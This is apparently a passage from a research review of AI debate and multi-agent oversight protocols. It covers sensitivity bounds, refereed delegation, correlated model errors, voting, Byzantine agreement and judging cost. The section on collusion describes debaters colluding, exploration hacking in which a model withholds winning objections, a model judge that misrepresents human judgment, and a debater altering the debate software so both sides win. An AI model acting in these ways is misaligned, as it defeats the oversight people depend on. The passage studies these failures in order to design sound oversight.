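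How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced the original version, reports a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. The method is to take a majority vote over the evidence, which works only if the errors are independent, as with repeated debates.

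But the rules don't check whether the evidence is independent. Suppose Alice supports her change to the shop's code with nine sets of tests, and all nine send orders one at a time. The majority verdict is stable, since five results would have to change to overturn it. But all nine miss the double sale for the same reason, so the verdict is wrong. The debate can establish what most of the tests show, but someone else has to decide whether nine similar tests are worth more than one. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if even three pieces of evidence were independent, and leave the question open.

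### Where Bob should look

Li and colleagues use the same stability condition in a simpler protocol, in which Bob picks a sub-claim at random instead of estimating probabilities. The odds of picking each one come from fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few wrong answers could overturn a conclusion.

Suppose Alice has answered every sub-claim, and an agreed rule turns her answers into a conclusion. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them, and no others, would reverse the conclusion. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. It can also be defined by weighting the blocks instead, again with weights of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any given answer have a combined weight of at most 1. The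 fractional block sensitivity is then the largest possible total weight of the blocks. The two definitions give the same number by linear programming duality.

In the example of the 99 papers, Alice counts 66 in support. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of those 66, since fewer errors would leave the majority intact. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other papers zero therefore satisfies the condition, and the weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each paper with probability equal to its share of the total weight, so here he chooses one of the 66 at random. His chance of catching a false claim is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity, or about one in four.

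The sensitivity depends heavily on how large a majority Alice claims.

| Papers Alice counts in support, out of 99 | Fewest wrong ones that would overturn the majority | Fractional block sensitivity | Minimum chance that one random check catches a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

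If the claim is false, a higher count is easier to catch because more of the papers on Alice's list must be wrong. A liar would therefore prefer to claim the narrowest possible majority, which is why the protocol limits sensitivity.

The best weights are often unequal. Suppose a conclusion holds only if one key premise is true and a majority of nine studies support it, and Alice says that the premise and all nine studies hold up. A false premise is enough to overturn the conclusion, so the premise needs a weight of 1. At least five studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so each study needs a weight of only 1/5. The weights add up to 2.8, and dividing each by that total shows that Bob should check the premise 36 percent of the time and each study 7 percent of the time. He then catches any false conclusion with probability at least 36 percent. If he gave all ten the same chance, he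 would catch a false premise only 10 percent of the time.

### From one check to a whole debate

In the full protocol, Alice answers the main question and splits it into sub-claims, with an answer to each. These answers must produce her answer to the main question. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity, and Alice loses immediately if it is above the limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim using the weights, and Alice splits it the same way. After d levels, the judge answers the leaf question, and Alice wins if the judge's answer matches hers.

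Suppose Alice's main answer is false. Reversing just her wrong answers to the sub-claims would make every answer correct and so reverse her conclusion. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, whichever they are, and their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight of all the sub-claims is at most ρ, so Bob picks one she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

Alice now has to defend a false answer again, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the probability that she has already lost or is left with a false answer to the leaf question is at least ρ^(−d). Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on her answers, not know which of them are wrong, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no extra advantage.

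With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is at most (63/64)^n, which falls below 1 percent at 293 runs. If Alice splits each claim into 99 sub-claims, the complete argument has 970,299 leaf questions, but the judge answers only 293. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run if the judge makes no mistakes.

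This reduction in runs disappears if the arguments are fragile. With a sensitivity of 50, as in a 50-to-49 majority, three levels would require about 576,000 runs for the same 99 percent. Deep arguments need many runs even when they are stable, and ten levels at a sensitivity of 4 would take about 4.8 million. Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim she states, so the protocol doesn't help with true claims whose parts are too hard for her.

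### Why random checks cannot do much better

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better with the same kind of information. Suppose a checker sees Alice's whole tree of sub-claims, has an honest Bob's help, and can choose each question based on earlier answers. If every split in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ, and the checker is wrong with probability at most δ whatever the true answers are, the checker must ask at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d questions. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 1 percent error rate, that is 63 questions. The protocol's 293 runs are within a factor of five of this limit, and the ratio doesn't grow with the depth of the argument.

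The proof starts with a case in which Alice's claim is true. High sensitivity means that there are many ways to overturn the conclusion, so at least one sensitive block must consist of leaf questions that the checker seldom asks. Reversing the answers in that block makes the claim false, but the checker sees the same answers as before unless it asks about the block. It will therefore usually give the same verdict in both cases, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

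The limit counts both the questions the judge answers and those Bob answers by predicting what she would say, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may check only one step but Bob has to go through all of them.

The proof also assumes that every leaf question is different and that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for particular judgments. If ten leaf questions are the same, one answer settles them all. The second assumption treats the judge as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate has done. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to relax this assumption, or perhaps exploit Alice's own computational limits.

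Chen and colleagues show that a verifier needs to ask a black box only one question, even if the computation is fragile, provided that the black box's answers follow a polynomial of low degree and the liar is limited to polynomial time. A database's answers can be made to follow such a polynomial. But the result depends on the answers having a known algebraic form, and nobody has found one for an engineer's opinion of a piece of code.

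Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around the limit for mathematics. Debaters could write their mathematical sub-claims as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for the sub-claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This doesn't cover long arguments that depend on human judgment and in which every step must be right. Alice's claim that her code works on every input could easily depend on such an argument.

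Barnes describes what it would take to accept some of these arguments. In the primality example, both debaters know enough mathematics that they would quickly notice a false step in the proof that the test works, but they have no such ability when they search for a factor. A protocol that could distinguish these two situations could accept a long, fragile argument if the debaters were able to notice a flaw and found none, but none of these three protocols can make that distinction.

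## What if the honest opponent is missing?

A debate can expose a false claim only if Bob tries to expose it. Even if he tries, he may fail because Alice's argument is obfuscated and he lacks the computation to find the flaw. The judge may also hear no objection at all, because Bob is helping Alice or has made the same mistake.

### One honest server is enough

A problem from cryptography shows what the honest participant contributes. A client with a slow computer has several servers run a long calculation, but trusts none of them. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum show that the client can determine the correct result as long as at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one.

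Their general protocol resembles the debate about the charity's ledger. Suppose the calculation takes 1,048,576 steps and two servers report different results. Both began with the same program and input, so there must be a first step at which their records of the computer's memory differ. The client asks each server for its record at the halfway point. If the two records match, the first difference lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. After 20 rounds of halving, the client has found a step where the records match before it and differ after it. The client carries out that step and sees which server is wrong. To keep the messages short, the servers send a hash of each record, which is a kind of fingerprint. A server can't change a record later without changing its hash, as long as nobody can find two records with the same hash.

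With ten servers, the client can settle disagreements between two servers at a time and dismiss the loser. An honest server never loses, so the client gets the right result even if the other nine servers agree on the same wrong one, which a majority vote would return.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), protocols like theirs are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted server, and one of them is in commercial use.

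An honest server only has to run the program, but when the dispute is about code or evidence, Bob must be able to recognize a false claim and willing to expose it. The one-honest-party condition fails if he lacks either the ability or the will.

### When nobody objects

If both servers return the same wrong result, they have no dispute, so the client never checks a step. A debate can fail in the same way while appearing to work. Suppose Bob secretly helps Alice defend her false total of $84,310. Alice puts the whole $300 error on receipt 700 and gives true figures for everything else. Bob disputes the first half of the ledger, where all her figures are true, and after ten rounds the judge looks at receipt 12. It matches Alice's figure, so the judge accepts the total. The judge has followed the rules and read the receipt correctly, but her verdict is no better evidence for the total than Alice's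 own claim.

The judge would have done slightly better to pick a receipt at random, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error. Protocols with well-chosen random checks depend less on Bob's motives. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a trusted program could replace Bob if it can calculate the odds of picking each sub-claim and make the random draw.

A shared blind spot leaves the same record as collusion. If neither Alice nor Bob considers simultaneous orders, Bob will tell the engineer that he found no fault in the shop's code, just as he would if the code were correct. His answer therefore shows only that the code has no fault that he can find and would report. A team can estimate what he can find by planting faults in correct code and counting how many he reports. This doesn't rule out collusion, since a colluding Bob might report the planted faults and keep quiet about the real ones.

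Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that participants who are honest about the question may disclose information they should not, even when Bob is honest and the verdict is right.

### Would two copies of a model collude?

The main reason to expect no collusion is that debate is a zero-sum game. If Bob ignores Alice's lie, he loses a debate he could have won. If he exposes such lies even occasionally, training should teach him to do it more often.

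Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but they expected this to make matters worse. Nobody has an independent definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the debaters could agree on false statements that sound consistent. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that debaters gain a reason to collaborate once the rewards are no longer zero-sum. Rules that let both sides win by agreeing therefore weaken the protection that zero-sum rewards provide.

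The main reason for concern is that Alice and Bob may be the same model. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. But then every point Bob gives up goes to a copy of himself, so the model as a whole loses nothing when he keeps quiet. Ordinary training should still break up this collusion, since it rewards each side's statements separately. For the collusion to last, the model would probably need a goal besides its score and enough understanding of its training to protect that goal.

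Buhl and colleagues describe how this could happen through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a high-scoring strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. A debater might, for example, never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. Zero-sum rewards don't help if Bob never makes the winning objection. The two copies might not need to communicate, since the same weights could lead both to the same decision.

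The collusion could also involve more than the two debaters. Buhl and colleagues consider a model that stands in for the human judge and deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Irving and colleagues imagine a misaligned Alice who breaks into the debate software and changes it so that both sides always win. Bob could win by reporting the attempt, but once it had succeeded, he would have no reason to report it.

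Nobody seems to have measured how often debaters in a zero-sum game collude without being told to. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but do not study it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests monitors on collusion that the experimenters induced, and leaves uninstructed collusion for later work.

To test for exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues propose keeping Alice fixed after training and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob has found no strong objection that he wasn't already using. But her reward would also hardly fall if Bob kept holding back during the extra training. A different model in Bob's role would be less likely to hold back, but it would have to be about as capable as Alice.

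### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured shared mistakes much more thoroughly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks at multiple-choice questions that two models both answered incorrectly. With three wrong options, two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models picked the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, so replacing Bob with a better model from another company won't necessarily remove the shared mistakes.

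Models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

The choice of models still matters a lot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. For four pairs of models tested on difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 percent. A team could measure it for its own candidate models before choosing one to play Bob.

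Having many models doesn't solve the problem if the verdict goes to the majority. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so a protocol in which one correct participant could always prevail would have had a correct participant for almost every question. But some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and a model that guessed couldn't have shown the others why they were wrong.

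### What a vote needs

In a group discussion that ends in a vote, a lone correct member cannot appeal to a judge, so the group needs a correct majority. Suppose five members vote on whether a code change is correct, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 84 percent of the time.

If one member always votes for the wrong answer, at least three of the other four must be right. The probability of that is 0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3, or 65 percent, which is worse than asking a single honest member. If two members always vote wrong, all three others must be right, and the probability falls to 0.7³, or 34 percent.

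| Members | Always wrong | Correct votes needed from the others | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 of 5 | 84% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 65% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 34% |
| 15 | 0 | 8 of 15 | 95% |
| 15 | 3 | 8 of 12 | 72% |
| 15 | 6 | 8 of 9 | 20% |

A larger group helps only while the share of dishonest members is small. If the honest members are right 70 percent of the time, most votes will be correct on average only if less than about 29 percent of the group always votes wrong. Above that share, a larger group does worse than a smaller one with the same proportion of liars.

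The rows without liars illustrate the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for an odd number of independent voters who choose between two answers and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right. A larger group of such voters is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

A wider voting margin also makes the majority more likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it leads by d votes. If each member is right 70 percent of the time, that probability is 1/(1 + (0.3/0.7)^d). A three-to-two majority is therefore right 70 percent of the time, the same as one member alone. A four-to-one majority is right 93 percent of the time, and a unanimous five 99 percent. These figures depend on the votes being independent.

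Shared mistakes can break that assumption before the members talk to each other. Suppose one question in five contains a misleading detail that lowers each member's chance of being right to 20 percent, while on all other questions the chance is 82.5 percent. Each member is still right 70 percent of the time overall. But a majority of five is now right 78 percent of the time instead of 84, and even a very large group would be right only about 80 percent of the time, because it would almost always get the misleading questions wrong.

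*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the loss as a smaller number of independent voters. If γ is the correlation between members' votes, n members are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. With γ at 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges was worth about two. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how much this could reduce accuracy. If nine members are each right 70 percent of the time but are worth only two independent voters, their majority is right about 73 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if they were independent.

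### What discussion does to the votes

Discussion makes the votes depend on each other by design. If two of five reviewers notice the double sale in the shop's code, they may convince the other three or give in to them. Either way, the engineer receives a tally of five to nothing, but she can't treat it as five separate opinions.

Whether discussion beats an immediate vote depends on which of these happens more often. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models this using the accuracy of a member working alone and the rate at which members withhold dissent. Below a critical rate of withholding, discussion can correct a group that starts with a wrong majority. Experiments may disagree about the value of discussion because some tested groups below that rate and others tested groups above it.

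Language models are easily drawn toward a majority. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o answered exam questions after seeing answers from four peers. Its accuracy was 5.6 percent when no peer was right, 14.0 percent when one was, 61.2 percent when two were and 89.2 percent when three were. A single correct peer raised accuracy by only about 8 percentage points, whereas in refereed delegation a single honest server decides the outcome. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also finds that pressure from a wrong majority discourages members from making their own corrections.

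More rounds of discussion can make the vote tally less informative. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three rounds of discussion improved majority accuracy only a little and produced more unanimous errors than each model reflecting alone. Over twelve rounds, the effective number of independent voters fell. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that discussion and independent answering don't differ significantly in accuracy when both use the same rule for combining answers.

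### Agreement is not truth

Computer scientists have studied Byzantine agreement since about 1980. In this problem, members of a group exchange messages and every honest member must reach the same decision, even though faulty members may do anything, including telling different members different things. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the classical result for groups in which everyone can message everyone else. A procedure that guarantees agreement exists if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the number of members and B is the number of faulty ones. A group of four can therefore tolerate one faulty member, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

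An example with three reviewers, A, B and C, shows why the requirement is so strict. If C tells A to reject a code change, and B then tells A that C said to approve it, A can't tell whether C gave them different messages or B is misreporting what C said. The threshold applies only if members can't sign their messages, because unforgeable signatures would let B prove what C had told him.

This trick is impossible when all members read the same transcript, as they usually do in a group discussion. But even a perfect procedure for agreement would guarantee only that the honest members decide alike. If three honest reviewers all miss the double sale and a fourth is faulty, the procedure guarantees that the three will agree that the code is correct. Byzantine agreement doesn't test whether the decision is true, whereas refereed delegation can work with a single honest server because the client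 can test the disputed step.

Groups of language models often fail even to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had copies of two small Qwen3 models try to settle on one number. An agreement was valid if the number was any honest member's starting number. With no faulty members, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of sixteen. Warning the stronger model that there might be disruptive members lowered its rate of agreement from 75.4 percent to 59.1 percent.

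Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four disruptive members to a group of eight honest ones. Agreement became rarer, although the classical threshold allows up to three faulty members in such a group. Most of the failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid number. Running out of time is less dangerous than agreeing on a wrong answer, because the engineer can see that the group has failed.

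Anand and Pappas tested a classical remedy in a group with 15 honest members. Before each honest member made its next proposal, a filter removed the highest and lowest numbers that member had received, as many from each end as there were faulty members. Agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. However, the faulty members in this experiment pushed toward extreme numbers, which are what the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated opponent could get past it. The filter also can't be applied to a vote on whether code is correct, because such a vote has no extreme values to remove.

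### Experiments with dishonest and mistaken members

The first experiments of this kind tested groups that divide up a task. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared several tasks and found that malicious members hurt code generation most, lowering performance by 22.6 percent. Berdoz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues in which a single deceptive model canceled the gains from combining several models' answers.

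*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) measured how a deceiver affects honest members' votes in groups whose members hold different pieces of evidence and must work out the facts together. It compared third-round votes in groups with and without a deceiver, excluding the votes of the deceiver and its honest counterpart. The share of votes for the truth was 50.6 percentage points lower in groups with a deceiver. Groups of Grok-4.5 did best without a deceiver and worst with one, and the share of these groups with a majority for the truth fell by 79.2 points.

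In the voting example, a liar adds one wrong vote and leaves the honest members' accuracy unchanged. Here the liar's own vote didn't count, so the whole loss came from its effect on the others. The effect may be smaller when every member has all the evidence and can check the liar's claims.

A member can do similar damage without lying. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave one or more members of three-model groups a false fact but didn't instruct them to deceive anyone. Without the false fact, groups of GLM-4.7-Flash answered 87.7 percent of 114 ethics questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 15.8 points (confidence interval 8.8 to 23.7) when one member received it and by 32.5 points when all three did. Giving one member a relevant true passage instead made no significant difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the loss.

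Confidence makes the problem worse. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models revise their answers more readily when their peers seem confident. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) finds that models that give in to pressure become confident in the wrong answer. Before the pressure, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.06. The pressure raised the wrong answer's probability by an average of 0.79. A member that gives in therefore becomes another confident supporter of the wrong answer.

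The same experiments show that members can mistake repetition for support. The model adopted a wrong answer 62.7 percent of the time when six different speakers gave it, and 74.7 percent of the time when it appeared six times with no speaker named.

More capable groups may be better at finding a dishonest member. In a game that Engels and colleagues based on the party game Mafia, five honest players discuss and vote to identify one dishonest player. Models with higher general ability played both roles better, and they improved more in the honest role. But the players know that one of them is dishonest, while a team of reviewers usually doesn't.

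If someone can test what a group's members claim, the group doesn't have to find the liar. If one reviewer out of five points to the lines where the shop's code releases the lock too early, the engineer can read those lines and ignore the vote count. She is more likely to hear about them if she collects the reviewers' verdicts and reasons before they see each other's.

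## What does judging cost?

The judge has to read what the participants write. For example, an engineer who asks five reviewers for their verdicts and reasons has to read all five responses. The judge also has to answer leaf questions, the protocol may have to run many times before its verdict is reliable, and the participants need computing time. A protocol can often reduce one of these four demands by increasing another.

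### Four costs on one ledger

The debate about the charity's ledger took ten rounds, and Alice gave two sums in each. She could instead write down all 1,024 entries at once, along with the 1,023 sums that combine them, two at a time, into the total. Bob would then name one figure, either a sum that doesn't equal its two parts or an entry that doesn't match its receipt. The judge would check only that figure.

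| Method | Figures the judge reads | Leaf questions | Runs | Figures Alice writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 1,024 receipts | 1,024 | 1 | The total |
| Halving debate | The total, 20 sums and one receipt | 1 | 1 | The total and 20 sums |
| Everything at once | Three at most | 1 | 1 | 2,047 |

In both debates, Alice and Bob each have to add up the whole ledger. The second debate saves the judge ten additions, but Alice has to write about a hundred times as much.

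One run is enough here because an honest Bob always finds the false figure. When he has to pick at random, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, a three-level argument can take 293 runs, each with its own leaf question. Answering a leaf question can take seconds if the judge only has to read a receipt, or a day if an expert has to decide whether a study has a serious flaw.

### The fewest bits a judge must read

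In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure of how much the judge must read, called debate query complexity (DQC). It applies to yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits (0s and 1s). Alice and Bob also write their messages in bits, with no limit on length. The judge can look up any bit of the input or the messages, and can choose each one based on what she has already read. The DQC of a question is the smallest number of bits she must read for the honest side to always be able to force the right verdict.

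The main technique is cross-examination, which works like the second ledger debate. It starts from a circuit, a network of simple gates that computes the answer. Each gate takes two bits and outputs a single bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

Suppose the question is whether at least two of three reviewers approved a code change. The first and third approved it, so the input is 1, 0, 1 and the right answer is yes, or 1. Alice claims the answer is 0. Four gates compute the answer from the input.

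| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer 1 AND reviewer 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Reviewer 1 OR reviewer 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Reviewer 3 AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (answer) | Gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Bob names gate 3. The judge looks up its two inputs, finds that both are 1, and sees that Alice's 0 is wrong. If Alice had also written 0 for gate 2, her value for gate 3 would have followed from its inputs, but gate 2 would have been wrong, and Bob would have named it instead. She can't avoid an error somewhere, because if every value followed from its inputs, the last gate would show the true answer. If she writes 1 for the last gate, she contradicts her own claim, so Bob names that gate and wins.

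If the answer really is 0, Alice writes the true values, and no gate that Bob names will help him.

The judge first reads which gate Bob has named. With s gates, that takes log₂ s bits. She then reads Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which makes three more. This gives the bound

DQC ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For the four gates above, the judge reads five bits, more than the three bits of the input. The saving appears in larger circuits. With 2²⁰ gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 values and Bob may have to check them all, but the judge reads only 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to what the judge reads.

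Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze a debate that follows a single path through the circuit, with the two sides taking turns choosing the next gate. The judge reads one bit for each level and one bit of the input at the end. This works well for shallow circuits, but if the million gates form 1,024 levels, she must read 1,025 bits instead of 23.

### How far a few bits can go

A cross-examination can also cover the judge's own work. Any problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and a circuit of polynomial size can do what that judge does. After the debate, Alice writes out every gate of the judge's computation and Bob names one that is wrong. The real judge then checks that one step instead of doing the whole computation herself.

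This is half of the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which states that

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

Here f is a yes-or-no question about n bits, and O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. The "/poly" means that the computer also receives advice of polynomial length, which can depend on the input's length but not on its content. So any question that a debate can settle with a polynomial-size judge, it can also settle with a judge that reads a logarithmic number of bits.

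The other half of the proof limits what such a judge can do. She always reads the same place first. The bit there sends her to one of two places, the first two bits together send her to one of four, and so on. If she reads ℓ bits, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places she could read. When ℓ is a constant times log n, that number is polynomial, so the debate can leave out all the other messages, and a polynomial-length table, which serves as the advice, can list her every move.

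The same count gives a lower bound. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, so she needs at least log₂ n bits. Even if she chooses at random where to look and may be wrong a third of the time, she still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

In the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the constant in front of log n can differ from problem to problem. The theorem is therefore weaker than their claim that an input of a million bits takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates, for example, the formula gives 63 bits for an input of 2²⁰ bits, which is still very few.

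Nobody is likely to prove anytime soon that some ordinary problem needs many more bits than the minimum. If a polynomial-time problem needed log₂ n + 6 bits, its circuits would need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n.

### What a count of bits leaves out

Like the earlier PSPACE theorem, this one assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The assumption hardly matters for a fixed circuit of a million gates, since an ordinary computer can evaluate every gate. It matters more when an argument can contain a flaw that nobody has enough computing power to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power.

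They also leave open what happens when the judge is opaque, such as a large language model. The proof requires Alice to write out the judge's computation gate by gate, which she can't do for human judgment. The engineer can still use cross-examination if Alice writes out her argument in steps that a person can check. Each step then takes the place of a gate, and the main resource that judging uses is the time it takes to judge one step.

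Bits are a poor measure of that time. Twenty-three bits is less than three letters of ordinary text, and 20 of them only tell the judge where to look. When Bob pointed the engineer to four lines of the shop's code, she read perhaps 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, but most of her effort went into working out what happens when the code releases a lock too early. The more useful result for a human judge is that she has to check only one place. The paper also leaves open whether debates between real language models need as little checking as the theory predicts.

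### Minutes and words per verdict

Rahman and colleagues found that people took about 11 minutes on average to judge a claim about COVID-19, whether they used debate or consultancy. That time included giving written feedback in each of the three rounds and writing an explanation at the end. Debate's higher accuracy in that experiment therefore didn't come from longer judging.

The 448 debates took about 82 hours to judge, or about 11 minutes each. Accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points over the judges' first answers, which is about 31 more correct verdicts. Each additional correct verdict took roughly two hours and forty minutes of judging. The experiment didn't test what the judges could have achieved by spending the same 11 minutes looking for evidence themselves.

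Shorter formats take much less time. In a pilot for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the better half of the judges took a median of 73 seconds to answer after the opening arguments and another 56 seconds after the counterarguments. They then saw the passage and took a median of 117 seconds to answer again. Checking the passage took about as long as judging the debate, so a debate saves time only if the source is much longer or harder to understand.

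Transcript length is a rougher measure. Sessions in Michael and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers report that debates between people were 68 percent as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. But debaters wrote more per round, and multiplying the averages suggests that judges of debates read only about 11 percent less text.

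The judges in that experiment had a reason to be brief, because their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Another round was worthwhile if they could expect it to raise that probability from 80 to 83 percent, for example. A judge who reported 50 percent at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies with a human consultant, so by this measure judges would have done better to skip the consultancies and report 50 percent. But judges could also stop too early. In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides.

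Using several judges multiplies the time spent judging. Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into threes. The majority verdict was right 62.5 percent of the time, and 65.3 percent when more confident judges had more weight. In a separate condition, small groups of judges discussed the debate for three to ten minutes before answering again. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

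A team can also discard verdicts the judge is unsure of. In the same experiments, keeping only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75.0 percent. But only 27.6 percent of verdicts met that standard, so each verdict kept required 3.6 times as much judging.

### Equal-budget comparisons

A protocol that uses more resources than another may be more accurate for that reason alone. Khan and colleagues therefore gave a consultant twice as many words as each of the two debaters. An equal-budget comparison measures the accuracy of both methods when each has the same amount of whichever resource is scarce.

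In a group discussion with a vote, there is no judge whose time must be limited, so the budget is usually a number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If three models discuss a question for three rounds, they write nine answers. The natural comparison is with self-consistency, where one model answers the question nine times independently and a majority vote decides.

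*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) makes this comparison with small models. Discussion beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on grade-school math, 6.6 on exam questions and 5.7 on common-sense questions. It had no advantage over nine independent answers on any task.

The two methods wrote almost the same number of tokens, but discussion used 3.4 times as many in total because the models kept rereading one another's answers. Suppose three models each write a 500-token answer in each of three rounds, for a total of 4,500 tokens. If each model reads all three answers from the previous round before writing in rounds two and three, the group also reads 9,000 tokens. Reading grows with the square of the group's size, so nine models would write 27 answers and read 162. The models in *When Debate Helps* (2026) see only clipped versions of their peers' answers, which limits how much they read.

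Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study what happens when reading leaves less room for reasoning. Each model has a window of W tokens for everything it reads and writes. With n models in the group, the number of tokens left for a model's own reasoning is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c,

where q is the length of the question, m the length of one message from another model, and c a small fixed overhead. Suppose W is 4,000, q is 200, m is 400 and c is 100. A model working alone has 3,700 tokens for reasoning, a member of a group of five has 2,100, and a member of a group of nine has only 500. If the problem takes 800 tokens to solve, most members of the largest group will fail to finish. Each new member adds a vote but takes 400 tokens from everyone else, so there is a best group size. For one small model on grade-school math, the theory put it at about five.

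Nguyen and colleagues then compared discussion with self-consistency in 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93 percent of them, and discussion was significantly better in only 0.5 percent. The gap was largest with small windows and nearly vanished with large ones, so the 93 percent figure depends partly on how many small windows they tested.

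A method can also use more tokens and still do worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares discussion with self-correction, in which models revise their answers without seeing each other's. These are its results on difficult exam questions, with token counts in brackets.

| Model | One ordinary answer | One long answer | Self-correction, three rounds | Discussion, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
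| Qwen | 57.3% (253) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

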